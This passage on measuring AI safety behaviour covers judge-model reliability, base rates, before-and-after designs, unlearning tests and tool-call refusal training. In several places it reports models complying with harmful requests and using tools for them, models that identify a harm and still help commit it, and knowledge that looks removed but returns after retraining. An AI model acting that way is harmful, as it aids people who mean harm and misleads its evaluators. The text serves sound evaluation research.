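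Kappa also doesn't show whether errors are mostly false alarms or misses. Here the judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed only three unsafe ones. Lin and colleagues found that in all 43 false alarms, the model refused clearly and then added something related but harmless, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could do instead. The judge coded these partial refusals as compliance. They resemble the reply that declines to write the letter and explains how to spot one.

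### When the behaviour is rare

Kappa depends both on how well the raters distinguish a behaviour and on how common it is. The first two rows of the table compare Li and colleagues' judge model, GPT-5.5, with their human reference codes. The third compares GPT-5.5 with another judge model, Claude Opus 4.8. The last compares Wang and colleagues' judge with a separate safety classifier.

| What the raters looked for | Responses | Agreement | Kappa |
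|---|---|---|---|
| An offer to help with something else | 77 | 96.1% | 0.92 |
| An explanation placed before the refusal | 77 | 96.1% | 0.55 |
| Hedging, as in "I may not be able to" | 75 | 98.7% | 0.00 |
| Full compliance with a direct harmful request | 1,175 | 98.3% | 0.65 |

The raters disagreed on three of the 77 responses in each of the first two rows. Across the whole study, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, while only 3% put an explanation first. When a feature is that rare, two raters can agree nearly all the time by answering "no", so chance agreement is very high and three disagreements lower the chance-corrected agreement score a lot.

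In the third row, the extreme case, GPT-5.5 coded no responses as hedged and Claude coded one, so they agreed on 74 of 75. Kappa is still 0, because a rater who gives every response the same code cannot agree with another rater more often than chance predicts.

The same thing can happen to a judge that looked excellent in validation. In Lin and colleagues' sample, people considered 37% of the responses unsafe. The judge caught 98.4% of those (183 of 186) and wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe ones (43 of 314). Suppose it keeps these error rates but now codes 10,000 responses from a model that complies harmfully only 2% of the time:

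| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually safe | 8,458 | 1,342 | 9,800 |
| Actually unsafe | 3 | 197 | 200 |
| Total | 8,461 | 1,539 | 10,000 |

The judge now flags 15.4% of responses as harmful compliance, nearly eight times the true rate. Only 12.8% of its flags are correct (197 of 1,539), compared with 81% in the original sample. Raw agreement is still 86.5%, but a judge that labelled every response safe would reach 98%. Kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.20.

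The low kappa reflects a real problem, since anyone who acts on the judge's flags will get nearly seven false alarms for every harmful response. Some statisticians still consider kappa's dependence on the base rate a flaw, and it does mean that a kappa from one mix of responses is a poor guide to the kappa for another. A researcher who publishes the full table of counts, as Lin and colleagues did, lets readers recalculate kappa for the mix they expect.

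### Correcting a measured rate

If the error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered from the measured one. Let p be the true rate of harmful compliance, s the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate q consists of correct flags and false alarms:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

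p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.154 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137) comes to 0.02, the 2% that went in.

The correction is unreliable when the behaviour is rare, because it subtracts one number from another of similar size. Lin and colleagues' estimate of f is based on 314 safe responses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 18%. If an evaluator measured a rate of 15.4%, the corrected rate would be about 6% with f at 10% and below zero with f at 18%. The evaluator could conclude only that the true rate was between zero and about 6%, even before allowing for other sources of error.

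*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the share of flags that are correct. This works if people have checked flags from the same set of responses, although it leaves out harmful responses the judge missed. If the share comes from a different set, the result can be badly wrong. In the example, multiplying 15.4% by the 81% from the original sample would give 12.5%, six times the true rate.

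Even s and f may differ from one set of responses to another. In a different test by Lin and colleagues, the judge flagged only 2.9% of one model's responses, and 0.6% with the safety method on. A judge that wrongly flagged 13.7% of harmless responses would almost certainly have flagged far more, so its false alarm rate must have been much lower in this test. The example with 2% therefore shows how much the base rate can matter, but it does not predict how this judge would perform in ordinary use.

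The way a model refuses probably explains some of the difference. The judge's false alarms were refusals that included related material, which a one-sentence refusal doesn't have. Li and colleagues found that 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, while several newer models gave reasons far more often. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals also gave the user some other substantive help. A judge with this weakness could make a model that offers help when it refuses look more dangerous than one that refuses briefly.

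This complicates Lin and colleagues' claim that their judge overstates harmful compliance and therefore, if anything, understates the benefit of their method. Their conclusion follows if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the method, because each measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by s − f, or about 0.85. If the method also changes how the model words its refusals, the judge could either overstate or understate the benefit. The safest course is to have people code a random sample of both flagged and unflagged responses from each model and condition being compared.

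### Where people disagree too

So far we have treated the human codes as correct, which is reasonable for a flat refusal but less so near the boundary between partial and full compliance. Wang and colleagues compared their judge's codes with human codes on 140 replies, and had two people code 50 replies independently. They used five codes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. The table gives kappa for three ways of grouping these codes.

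| Decision | Judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance or anything less | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Full or partial compliance, or neither | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| All five codes | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that two people with the same instructions often disagree about whether a model has fully complied, so no judge can agree closely with both of them. It doesn't show that the judge is better than a person at recognising full compliance, because the two figures come from different samples and the human one is based on only 50 replies.

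The judge identified 94% of the replies that people coded as full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of the replies it put in this category. Wang and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample. When they reweighted it to match the real mix of replies, the judge agreed with people on 98% of decisions about full compliance, and kappa rose to 0.67. The 58% stayed the same because they had drawn the sample according to the judge's codes. Much of the doubt concerns replies that one rater codes as full compliance and another as partial, so they report one rate that counts partial compliance and one that doesn't.

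Cohen's kappa in its basic form treats all disagreements alike. If one rater says "partial compliance" and the other "full compliance", that costs as much as "full refusal" against "full compliance". It also handles only two raters, who must both have coded every response. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, removes these limits:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement observed between the raters, and De is the disagreement expected if all their codes were shuffled at random among the responses. In Lin and colleagues' table, the raters disagreed on 46 of 500 responses, so Do is 0.092. Together they gave 1,000 codes, 588 "safe" and 412 "unsafe". Two codes drawn at random from this pool differ with probability 2 × 588 × 412 / (1,000 × 999), or 0.485. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.092 / 0.485 = 0.81, practically the same as kappa.

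Kappa and alpha differ on scales with more than two steps, because alpha can weight each disagreement by its size. If the four codes for the grandmother's letter are numbered 1 to 4 and disagreements are weighted by their squared distance, confusing partial with full compliance counts as 1, and confusing full refusal with full compliance counts as 9. Weighted kappa can do this too. But these weights assume that the steps are equally far apart, and the step from partial refusal to partial compliance may matter more than the others.

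Alpha can also skip missing codes, but it can't show what they would have been. A content filter stopped the judge from coding 30 further replies that Wang and colleagues had selected for their human check. People read these replies and found that all 30 were refusals or unusable responses, so the missing codes did not hide any harmful compliance.

Raters usually find it easier to decide whether a model refused than how well it refused. GPT-5.5 matched Li and colleagues' human codes with a kappa of 0.86 on whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all, but with a kappa of 0.59 on whether a refusal implied that the user ought to do something better instead. Claude Opus 4.8 found this implied criticism in only six of the 20 refusals where people had found it. In the other 14, it recorded that the model had offered or given other help.

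Barmina and colleagues had two students, one of them a doctoral student in psychology, code 50 responses on four questions. The two easy questions were whether the model refused and whether it referred the user to outside help, and both had yes-or-no answers. The two hard ones used scales from 1 to 5 to rate the response's use of psychological methods and its relevance to the user. The best of three candidate judges reached an overall kappa of 0.57 with one student and 0.61 with the other.

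The judge's scores also had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with each student's. These results are compatible, because a judge that always scores one point lower than a person ranks the responses identically but never gives the same score. This would matter little when comparing two models, but it would make the scores misleading as absolute grades. Barmina and colleagues use their judge for relative comparisons, and acknowledge that the question about psychological methods is inherently subjective. Good agreement on whether the model refused can raise the overall kappa and hide weak agreement on such a question.

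### An audit of flagged responses

The most pessimistic evidence about judge models comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026). The researchers collected 6,642 human codes for responses by four models in tests of their safeguards. Raters used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 and above counted as harmful. The researchers then tested four judge models from the literature on a subset of 2,746 responses. The raters had coded half of these as harmful and half as harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

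A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the result. Many judges score each response, and the evaluator sets the score at which a response counts as harmful. For one judge and one model, the researchers calculated how often a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. This happened 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the test, where 50% is chance.

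However, people coded only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This was sensible because most responses were plain refusals, and coding them all would have used up the budget. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) turned out to be harmful. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged the rest, and the sample left out the easy refusals that any judge would have coded correctly.

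This selection can make an accurate judge appear no better than chance. Lin and colleagues' judge was right on 90.8% of its 500 responses. Suppose the audit were repeated with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, all chosen from those this judge had flagged. An exact copy of the judge would flag them all again. It would be right about every harmful response and wrong about every harmless one, so its accuracy would be exactly 50%.

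The four judges in the audit may share StrongREJECT's weaknesses, even though they were not copies of it, so the near-chance figure doesn't mean that judge models get half of all responses wrong. The audit also doesn't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody coded the responses it didn't flag as harmful.

The finding about flagged responses still matters because evaluators report flags as harmful compliance. It suggests that asking a second judge to confirm the first one's flags achieves little. The researchers also found some harmful requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges had coded wrongly. Agreement between judges may therefore reflect a shared mistake.

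The researchers propose testing models on only the 41 requests whose responses judges code most accurately, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This makes scores more trustworthy but changes what they measure. If judges recognise explicit violence more easily than subtle propaganda, the smaller test will include fewer requests for propaganda, and a model that readily writes propaganda may get a good score.

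### Consistent codes that measure the wrong thing

Searching for fixed phrases by computer is perfectly reliable, because the same response gets the same code every time. Lin and colleagues used this method to calculate refusal rates, alongside the judge model's codes for harmful responses. Their list contains obvious phrases such as "I cannot", but also "avoid", "It's important to note" and "Hello!". A fraudulent letter that began with "Hello!" would count as a refusal, even though the model had written the letter.

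The two methods can contradict each other. For one model without the safety method, the phrase list classified 62% of responses to harmful questions as refusals, and the judge rated 51.6% as harmful. These figures add up to 113.6%, so if they describe the same responses, at least 13.6% were counted as both refusals and harmful. Some of these were probably partial refusals that the judge misclassified, and others may have been compliant responses that contained a listed phrase.

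Raters can also apply a rule consistently when the rule is doubtful. Nichols and colleagues (2010) studied 63 role plays of adolescents refusing an offer, and found that adolescents and the prevention programme's coders disagreed about which refusals work. Under a manual that gives points for a firm voice and a stated reason, trained coders can agree almost perfectly on who showed them, and so have a high kappa, even if teenagers at a party would ignore such refusals.

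The adolescents can also misjudge how well a refusal works. They know their friends better than the coders do, but they may prefer a refusal that sounds cool to one that ends the pressure. Checking either group's ratings requires outside evidence, such as whether the person making the offer gives up.

Studies of how models refuse have the same gap. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals in conversations about suicide and self-harm told users that what they asked for was wrong, and they worry that this could deepen a distressed person's shame. But they coded the models' words and did not test how users reacted. Barmina and colleagues caution that high scores for supportive refusals are not direct evidence that users are safer, and call for a study that follows people who receive such refusals.

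## Measuring change before and after training

A school that wants to know whether a safety course works can test its pupils before and after the course. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1966), by Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, is the standard guide to such comparisons. Campbell and Stanley checked 16 research designs against 12 common threats to valid inference, and classed the school's design as "pre-experimental" because it has one group and no comparison. Wuensch (2022), in *The Pretest-Posttest Design With No Control Group*, attributes the label to the design's serious problems. Most of these problems arise because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the course.

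### Gains without training

Outside events can change people between the tests before and after training. *One-Group Designs*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of students whose attitudes to illegal drugs change during an anti-drug course. The cause might be a television programme about drugs that they watched in the same weeks, or news that a celebrity had died of an overdose.

People also change by themselves, which researchers call maturation. Over a year-long course, teenagers may become less impulsive regardless of what they are taught. Patients often get better without treatment too. *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review of depression studies in which patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average. A clinic with no comparison group would have credited this improvement to its therapy.

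Taking the first test can itself teach people how to respond. In the trial by Reis and colleagues, the girls who took only the traffic course also improved on the in situ test, perhaps because they had already met an actor in the first one. Without this comparison group, the researchers might have attributed a similar improvement to the abuse-prevention programme.

The measure can also change, for example when new raters replace the old ones or the second test has easier questions. Even if the questions stay the same, people may answer them differently. James Madison University's *Threats to Validity* describes students who have to complete a 100-item test before they can leave a six-hour workshop on alcohol. They rush through it and answer at random, so their scores show no gain even if they learned a lot.

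A subtler problem is regression to the mean. People who score very low on one test usually score closer to the average on the next, because part of their low score was bad luck. If both tests have the same average and spread, and reliability r, the expected second score is:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Suppose children average 1.5 on the gun-safety scale from 0 to 3, and a single test has a reliability of 0.3. A child who scored 0 should score about 1.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 1.5) = 1.05 on the next test. A researcher who trained only the children who scored 0 would see their average rise by about a point even if the training did nothing.

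Some of the results for training on the spot look a little too good, because a child who fails one test may pass the next without training. This may be true of some of the children in Gatheridge's experiment who failed in situ and then succeeded after one session. Hanratty and colleagues guarded against this better by testing each child at least three times before any training. A child who fails 30% of the time will fail three independent tests in a row only 2.7% of the time.

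Finally, the people who take the second test may not be the same people who took the first. *An Evidence-Based Education Program for Adults about Child Sexual Abuse ("Prevent It!")* compared the answers that adults in western Canada gave before and after a workshop. Three months after the workshop, 195 of 312 people returned the questionnaire. Suppose that 60% of those 195, or 117 people, had started doing more to protect children. If none of the 117 non-respondents had changed, the figure for all 312 would be 37.5%. If all of them had, it would be 75%. The lower end seems more likely, since people who have done nothing since a workshop have less reason to return a form about it.

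Several of these problems can occur in one study. *Development of the Training Program on Child Abuse Prevention for Citizens (TCAP-C)* followed community leaders in Tokyo from September 2021 to March 2022. Of the 111 who answered before the course, 94 answered three months after it. Their knowledge scores were still higher than at the start, but two kinds of behaviour that had improved after one month, learning about the subject and watching over children, no longer differed from the starting level. The effect of the course may have faded, or the improvement at one month may have had another cause. Covid restrictions, for example, changed during those months and could have affected how often people saw their neighbours' children.

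### Adding a control group

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by randomly assigning some people to the training and others to a control group, and testing both groups twice. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (trained after − trained before) − (control after − control before)

If trained children's scores rise from 4 to 7 and untrained children's from 4 to 5.5, the training accounts for 1.5 of the 3 points gained. The untrained children also grew older, saw the same news and practised on the same test, and random assignment means that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Regression to the mean also affects both groups equally, even if the researchers admit only children with low scores.

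Dropout remains a problem even with a control group, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Someone who finds the training dull may stop coming, while a similar person in the control group has no training to drop out of. Children can also pass on what they learn to the control group when they talk in the playground. To prevent this, the *Cluster randomised-control trial for an Australian child protection education program* assigns whole schools to the training or control group, whereas an earlier study of the same programme assigned classrooms.

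Assigning whole schools makes the results less precise. Pupils at one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so a second pupil from the same school adds less information than a pupil from somewhere else. With m pupils per school and a correlation of ρ between the scores of pupils at the same school, the variance of the result increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

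The Australian researchers assumed a design effect of about 1.5, so 1,500 children in their trial would provide as much information as 1,000 children assigned individually. With 51 pupils per school, a correlation of only 0.01 between pupils in the same school produces a design effect of 1.5.

The control schools in this trial receive the programme after the six-month tests, which is fair to the children but ends the comparison. Only the schools that had the programme first take the tests at 12 and 18 months. By the last test, a child who was five at the start will be nearly seven, and the researchers will have no untrained children of that age to compare them with.

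A comparison with untrained children also cannot show whether the test covers more than the lessons. *Effectiveness of a predator avoidance program for elementary-aged youth* compared children who took a one-hour workshop or a three-hour class with a control group who had no training. On the day of the training, children in both courses knew more than the control group, and a month later they had kept most of their gains over the first test. But the evaluators had written the questions after watching the lessons, which the control group had never heard. The difference therefore shows that the children learned what the courses taught, but not whether they would recognise a danger the courses had not described.

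### When the pretest affects the training

A child who meets a strange man in the school corridor as a pretest may listen more carefully to a later lesson about strangers. Campbell and Stanley list this as an interaction between testing and training. An ordinary control group cannot reveal it, because only children who have both the pretest and the lesson show the extra benefit. A school that buys the course will not stage such an encounter first, so its pupils may benefit less than the children in the study.

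In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design with four randomly assigned groups. The last column shows invented results for a staged encounter.

| Pretest | Training | Children who refuse to go with the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 40% |

The training raised the rate by 30 points among children who had taken the pretest and by 20 points among those who hadn't. The school needs the second figure. The pretest alone raised the rate by 10 points (50% compared with 40%), and combining it with the training added another 10 points beyond their separate effects.

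The Solomon design needs a lot of people. The estimate of the combined effect compares two differences, each based on half the children, so its standard error is twice that of the average training effect. Detecting a combined effect as large as the training effect therefore takes four times as many children as detecting the training effect itself.

A simpler solution is to skip the pretest. With random assignment, the groups should be similar at the start, so a difference after training is evidence of an effect. This post-test-only design eliminates both the practice effect of the pretest and any interaction between the pretest and the training. But the researcher can't check whether the groups started out alike, or whether the people who dropped out had unusually low scores initially.

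A pretest can also make the result more precise, depending on how well it predicts the post-test. If the two scores correlate at r, adjusting for the pretest multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the number of people needed for the same precision by about half, while a correlation of 0.3, which is realistic for a single staged encounter, reduces it by only 9%.

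Subtracting each child's first score from the second can make the result less precise, because the difference includes the chance errors of both tests. Subtraction multiplies the variance by 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two scores, so it increases the variance whenever r is below 0.5. For an in situ test, a pretest therefore adds little precision and may make the child suspicious next time. The Australian researchers plan to ask children about imaginary situations before and after the programme, but to stage the encounter with a stranger only afterwards.

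Wolfe and colleagues used a post-training comparison to study how teenagers resist peer pressure. They observed 196 ninth-grade pupils from a larger cluster-randomised trial. Some had taken the Fourth R, a 21-lesson course that teaches skills such as negotiating and playing for time. The pupils role-played in pairs with older students, who put them under increasing pressure over drugs and alcohol, bullying, and sex.

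The trained pupils used different tactics from the others, but the two groups complied with the requests about equally often. Whether the course seems to have worked therefore depends on whether we measure tactics or compliance. Both results are useful to a teacher, because negotiating may help a pupil keep a friend even if it does not make him less likely to drink. The coding also matters, because a coder who gave points only for a flat "no" would have marked pupils down for playing for time, which the course had taught them to do.

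The course may still protect some pupils despite the equal compliance. Pupils knew they were in a role play. If few of them gave in to the actors, the course had little room to reduce that number. Each pair also shared a conversation, so one pupil's refusal could have encouraged the other to refuse.

### A stranger at school

Fryer and colleagues used a staged encounter as a pretest in an experiment at a Denver school in the 1980s. They randomly assigned 48 pupils, from kindergarten to second grade, either to a course on personal safety or to a waiting list. The course took 20 minutes a day for eight days and used role play. It taught the children to stay out of a stranger's reach and not to talk to him, take anything from him or go anywhere with him.

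Before and after the course, a research assistant posed as a stranger and asked each child to help with a task that would mean going off with him. A hidden camera recorded each encounter, and the children did not know it was a test. Four children missed one of the encounters, leaving 44 who had both.

The course made children less likely to go, although it did not work for every child. Fryer and colleagues warned that spoken and written questions about safety can misrepresent how vulnerable a child is. Their own results partly supported such questions, since children who scored higher on knowledge and attitudes after the course were more likely to have improved in the encounter. Children with higher self-esteem before the course were also more likely to have improved. These links come from only about two dozen trained children.

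In *Measuring Children's Retention of Skills to Resist Stranger Abduction*, Fryer, Kraizer and Miyoshi (1987) retested some of the 44 children six months later. Every child who had resisted the stranger after the first course did so again. The former control group had by then taken the course too, and all of them resisted. Fryer and colleagues also retaught four children who had failed earlier, and two succeeded.

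These results are encouraging, but the randomised comparison had ended. The former control group had now been trained, so there were no untrained children of the same age to compare them with. The children were also facing their third stranger in half a year, and some may have become wary of any adult who came to the school asking for help. Regression to the mean could also explain one or both of the successes among the four children who had previously failed.

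The former control group's improvement is more convincing than it would be in an isolated study, because the first group had also improved after the course, while these children were still waiting to take it. To explain both improvements, outside events would have had to help each group just after its own lessons. Practice at taking the test is harder to rule out, because it had built up by the time the second group was tested after the course.

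### When people change their standards

Researchers who study training often ask people to rate themselves before and after it. In the 1970s, the American psychologist George Howard found a problem with this method while he and his colleagues were evaluating a workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. The participants rated themselves as slightly more dogmatic after the workshop than before it. In interviews, they explained that they had not realised at the start how dogmatic they were.

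Howard called this a response shift. Training changes how people understand the scale, so the same number means something different before and after. Suppose a teenager rates her skill at refusing a drink as 7 out of 10 before a course. During the course, she finds that she can hardly get through a role play without giving in. By the end she refuses quite well, but she now knows what good refusing looks like and gives herself a 6, so her rating falls even though her skill has improved.

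A randomised control group does not solve this, because only the trained people change their standards. Howard's solution was to ask people after the training to rate both their present skill and the skill they had at the start. The teenager might now rate her starting skill as 3, which turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 3. In several of his team's studies, gains calculated this way agreed better with outside measures than gains calculated from ratings made before and after the training.

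People's memories of their earlier ability can also be biased. Someone who gave up three weekends for a course may remember having been worse than she was, because she wants to believe the course was worth the time. Researchers can partly check for this by asking the control group to rate their earlier ability too. If people who had no training also give their earlier selves low ratings, faulty memory probably explains some of the trained group's reported gain.

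Response shifts can also affect reports of behaviour. After a course on child abuse, a community leader in Tokyo may have a stricter idea of what counts as watching over a child, and so report doing it less often even though they do it as much as before. A staged encounter avoids this problem because raters score the child's behaviour, although their own standards can still drift.

### Before and after in an AI model

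An evaluator can save a copy of an AI model before training, which a psychologist cannot do with a child. The copy is a nearly exact control. It does not mature, is not affected by outside events, and cannot drop out. The evaluator can test both versions on the same afternoon with the same judge model. If each conversation starts afresh, nothing from the pretest carries over, so a Solomon design, which checks whether the pretest itself affects later results, would add little.

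The saved copy is not quite an exact control because model outputs are usually partly random. It may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so the evaluator has to send each request to both versions several times.

The evaluator also needs the model's files. Many evaluators can only use a model over the internet, and the company that runs it may replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or add a filter without telling them. If harmful compliance falls between March and June, the evaluator may credit a training method for a drop that a new filter caused. Some companies reduce this risk by offering dated versions that they promise not to change. The evaluator can also keep resending a set of requests that the training should not affect. If the responses to those change too, something other than the training has probably changed the results.

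Pretest items can get into a model's training data, even if the model has no memory of the pretest itself. Once a test is public, people discuss it online and copy its questions into other collections, and a developer may train on them without knowing it. The model can then learn to refuse the requests in the test and still comply with similar ones.

New requests can show how much of the fall in compliance is limited to requests that the model may have met in training. Suppose that the copy saved before training complies with 20% of both the old requests and a newly written set, so the two sets are about equally difficult. After training, the model complies with 3% of the old requests and 12% of the new ones. The 8-point fall on the new set is the better estimate of what the training achieved. The other 9 points of the 17-point fall on the old set apply only to requests that the model may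 have met in training. The evaluator should keep the new set private, or she will have the same problem next year.

Regression to the mean affects models just as it affects children. Developers often gather the prompts on which a model failed, train the model further and then retest it on the same prompts. Suppose that there are 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a 10% chance of compliance whenever someone sends it. About 100 of them will get a harmful response the first time. If the developer retests only those 100 without doing any training, about 10 will fail again:

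100 × 0.10 = 10

The failure rate on these prompts appears to have dropped by 90%, but the model has not changed. It would now fail on about 90 of the 900 prompts it handled safely the first time, but nobody is retesting those.

In practice, some prompts are more likely to get a harmful response than others. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the expected share of first-round failures that fail again is:

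Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

If each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of failing, about 100 fail in the first round and about 10 of those fail again in the second. If half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, about 100 still fail in the first round, but about 20 of those fail again. If 100 prompts always fail and the rest never do, all 100 fail again, and there is no regression to the mean. The developer does not need to know which case is closest to the truth, because she can retest the copy saved before training on the same 100 prompts. If that copy fails on 20 of them and the trained model fails on 18, she has little evidence that the training helped.

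### When the judge's errors change

A saved copy also does not stop a judge model from making different mistakes before and after training. Lin and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged refusals that included related but harmless material. Training a model to explain its refusals and offer alternatives will produce more such refusals, so the judge may wrongly flag more responses even if it has not changed.

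Suppose that the training works well and reduces true harmful compliance from 20% to 5%. The judge catches 98.4% of harmful responses both times, but its false alarm rate among harmless responses rises from 5% to 13.7%. The measured rates are:

- Before: 0.20 × 0.984 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23.7%
- After: 0.05 × 0.984 + 0.95 × 0.137 = 17.9%

The true fall is 15 points, but the measured fall is less than 6. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 5%, the evaluator would have measured a fall of about 14 points.

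The error can also make the training look more effective than it was. If true compliance stays at 20% but the model's refusals become shorter, so that false alarms drop from 13.7% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 30.6% to 23.7%. The developer could report a 7-point improvement even though the model is as willing to help with harmful requests as before. People can catch both mistakes by coding a sample of responses from each version without knowing which version produced each one.

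### A pilot of refusal training

Developers usually teach models to refuse in words, but a model with software tools can also do harm through a tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether this training also changes models' tool calls. They ran a small before-and-after experiment on seven models, each with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

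The researchers trained each model on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. The test used 296 other harmful behaviours, each paired with the address of a relevant web page. In the harmful version, they asked the model to use the page for the harmful purpose, and in the harmless version they asked it to summarise the same page. They recorded whether the model called a tool to fetch the page.

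In three models, the training reduced harmful calls and left harmless ones almost unchanged. The first column comes from the paper's main experiment, and the second is the first minus the fall that Nawal and colleagues report.

| Model | Harmful requests with a tool call, before | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 19.6 |
| Hermes-3 | 84.5% | 29.7% | 54.8 |
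| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 61.5 |

After training, these three still made the call for between 94.9% and 99.0% of the harmless requests. Learning to refuse in words had therefore partly carried over to the tool, but even the best of the three fetched the page for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

Among the other four models, Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell, from 100% to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating the start of a tool call. An evaluator who sent only harmful requests could have mistaken a lost ability to use the tool for greater caution.

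Nawal and colleagues call the study a pilot because they trained each model only once, with one recipe and one seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). The 296 requests measure each trained copy's behaviour fairly precisely. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the standard error of the fall is about 4 points or less. But with only one training run per model, the study cannot show how much the result would vary with another seed.

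The saved copy is also a limited control here because it has had no further training, whereas the trained copy has had 160 new examples, none of which used a tool. That alone might make a model use tools less. To separate this from the effect of the refusals, a researcher could train another copy on 160 harmless examples. Nawal and colleagues suggest comparing training on refusals, on tool calls and on both, with the same amount of training for each.

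Fewer tool calls also do not guarantee less harm, because a model that never opens the page can still answer from what it already knows. The tool in this experiment could only read, so it is unknown whether refusal training would carry over to a tool that sends messages or makes payments.

### Lower scores without lost knowledge

Developers sometimes train a model to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. This is called unlearning. They usually test it by asking the model the same questions on the subject before and after the training. If its score on four-option questions falls from 70% to 25%, the level of blind guessing, the knowledge seems to be gone.

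The score would look the same if the model still had the knowledge but had stopped using it in its answers. It might also have learned to give wrong or confused answers whenever the subject came up. Psychologists have long had this problem with human memory. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and timed himself as he learned them again. He measured what was left by the time he saved:

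savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If someone takes 20 minutes to learn a list, later can't recall any of it, and then relearns it in 12 minutes, the savings in learning time are 40%. A recall test before relearning would have given a score of zero, even though the person had clearly retained something of the list.

Studies of unlearning in AI models have found that briefly retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget can restore correct answers about the others. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because brief retraining on one set of facts could hardly have taught it an unrelated set.

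The inference is weaker when the two sets of facts are related, because the model may infer one from the other. The best control would be a model that had never seen any of the material and received the same retraining. If it stayed at 25% while the unlearned model went back up to 60%, the difference would have to come from knowledge that the unlearning had left behind. This control is usually unavailable because it requires training a large model from scratch without the material. Researchers can approximate this control by inventing facts and teaching them to only one of two copies of a model.

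A low score after unlearning may also come from general damage to the model. If the model now does badly on ordinary biology as well, its failure on questions about pathogens is not evidence that unlearning removed the intended knowledge. The evaluator also needs to test related harmless subjects, just as Nawal and colleagues needed harmless tool calls.

How useful a low score after unlearning is depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the claim is that ordinary users will not get the information from the public model, a low score on realistic requests is relevant evidence, even if the model still has the knowledge. If the developer plans to publish the model's files, anyone will be able to train it further, so the evaluator also has to measure how quickly further training brings the knowledge back.

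## What models say about harm and what they do

A model can have knowledge that it doesn't use, including knowledge about harm. It may describe a plan as harmful and then help to carry it out, like the practitioner in Bihar who names rehydration salts in a vignette and then prescribes something else. Researchers have looked for such gaps by asking a model to judge a harmful plan and then to assist with it, by asking it to predict whether it will refuse a request, and by comparing what it writes with the tool calls it makes.

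### Judging a harm and assisting with it

Some early safety tests used multiple-choice questions, in which the model picks the safest of several replies. *Fake Alignment* (2023) compared this format with open-ended questions on the same subjects. Several models wrote safe replies to the open-ended questions but picked unsafe options in the multiple-choice version, so they looked worse on the knowledge test than in practice. The paper suggested that the models had memorised what a safe reply looks like without understanding why it is safe. The format may also have contributed, since models of that period sometimes favoured an option because of its letter or position.

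Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, looked for the opposite gap, in which a model can identify a harm but still helps someone commit it. The study tested five open models, which anyone can download, from Google, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek. Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven domains. In one version of each scenario, the model had to identify the harm, analyse the violations and recommend protections, and in the other, the user asked for help committing the harm. Each model answered each version three times, for a total of 4,200 replies.

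A judge model gave each reply two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well it identified the harm and one for how much harmful guidance it gave. Bugaud counted a guidance score of 3 or more as assistance. A model showed a gap on a scenario if it scored at least 4 for identifying the harm in one version and at least 3 for guidance in the other. With five models and 20 scenarios, each domain had 100 model-scenario pairs.

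| Domain | Replies that assisted with the harm | Pairs with both identification and assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

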